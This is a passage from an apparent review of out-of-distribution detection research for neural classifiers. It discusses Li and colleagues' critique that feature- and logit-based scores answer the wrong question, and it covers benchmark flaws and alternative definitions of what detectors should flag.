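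This comparison favours the shortlist, because finding its best member requires labelled OOD data. Random shortlists of the same size are a fairer baseline. The gap was 36% smaller against them for near and middle shifts, and 65% smaller for far ones. On ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers, random shortlists did about as well as the rule.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that features show whether the network represents an input in an unusual way, and logits show whether its prediction among the known classes is uncertain. Neither establishes that the input comes from a different distribution, so better scores based on them may not solve the problem.

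In one experiment, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. Telling cats from vehicles does not require the features that distinguish cats from dogs, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 54%. Logit-based scores can also mistake familiar inputs for unfamiliar ones. Classifiers were unsure about familiar ImageNet photographs that contain several objects, and logit-based scores separated these photographs from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 60%.

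Even a perfect model of the training distribution need not give the best detector. Li and colleagues consider familiar inputs from a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD inputs from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. Flagging inputs that are improbable under the true training density gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Ranking them simply by how large they are gives 92.1%, but choosing that rule requires knowing which way the OOD inputs differ. (The percentages are the author's own calculation.)

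The best feature directions for detection also depend on the OOD dataset. When Li and colleagues used the OOD data to choose the principal components that best separated it from familiar images, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. But the best components for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others. ViM did not consistently beat simpler scores either.

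To estimate how well any feature-based detector could do, they trained a linear classifier on both familiar and OOD features and called its remaining error irreducible. On a difficult dataset, this error was still above 5% for a very large vision transformer. However, a linear classifier does not set a limit for nonlinear scores such as the residual length. If a feature is always 0 for familiar inputs and equally often 1 or −1 for OOD inputs, every linear score has an AUROC of 50%, while the feature's absolute value separates the two groups perfectly. (This counterexample is the author's own.)

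Li and colleagues also object to ensembles, arguing that uncertainty about the parameters should vanish with unlimited training data even though OOD inputs still exist. This assumes that the data determine the parameters. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) rejects that assumption for overparameterised networks, and the assumption also fails in the linear model when the training inputs have no component in some direction. The experiment that illustrates the objection fits only a last layer on fixed features, where enough varied examples can determine the weights in every direction.

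Some poor results come from errors in the benchmarks. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports that one OOD test set included a class from the training data. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 33% to 91%. The paper presents this as a complement to the argument of Li and colleagues, since a flawed benchmark can be repaired even if it addresses the wrong question.

Another reply is to change what detectors should flag. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) defines a model's scope as the inputs it gets right and proposes that detectors flag everything else. A detector should then accept an unfamiliar input that the model classifies correctly and flag a familiar one that it gets wrong. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) offers a definition between unfamiliarity and error, which covers inputs to which a model cannot or should not generalise.

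Which detector looks good depends on the goal. Behpour and colleagues found that, with a classifier trained on photographs, GradOrth detected sketches of known classes more easily (86% AUROC) than photographs of new classes (79%). The classifier could not be right about the new classes, but it could still be right about the sketches, so flagging every sketch would be a mistake for a user who cares about errors.

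To make a CIFAR-10 classifier unsure about unfamiliar images, Li and colleagues trained it with an additional set of OOD images and rewarded it for spreading its probabilities evenly across the classes for each of those images. Detection of new classes improved on most benchmarks, but accuracy on shifted images of the known classes fell by more than 10%.
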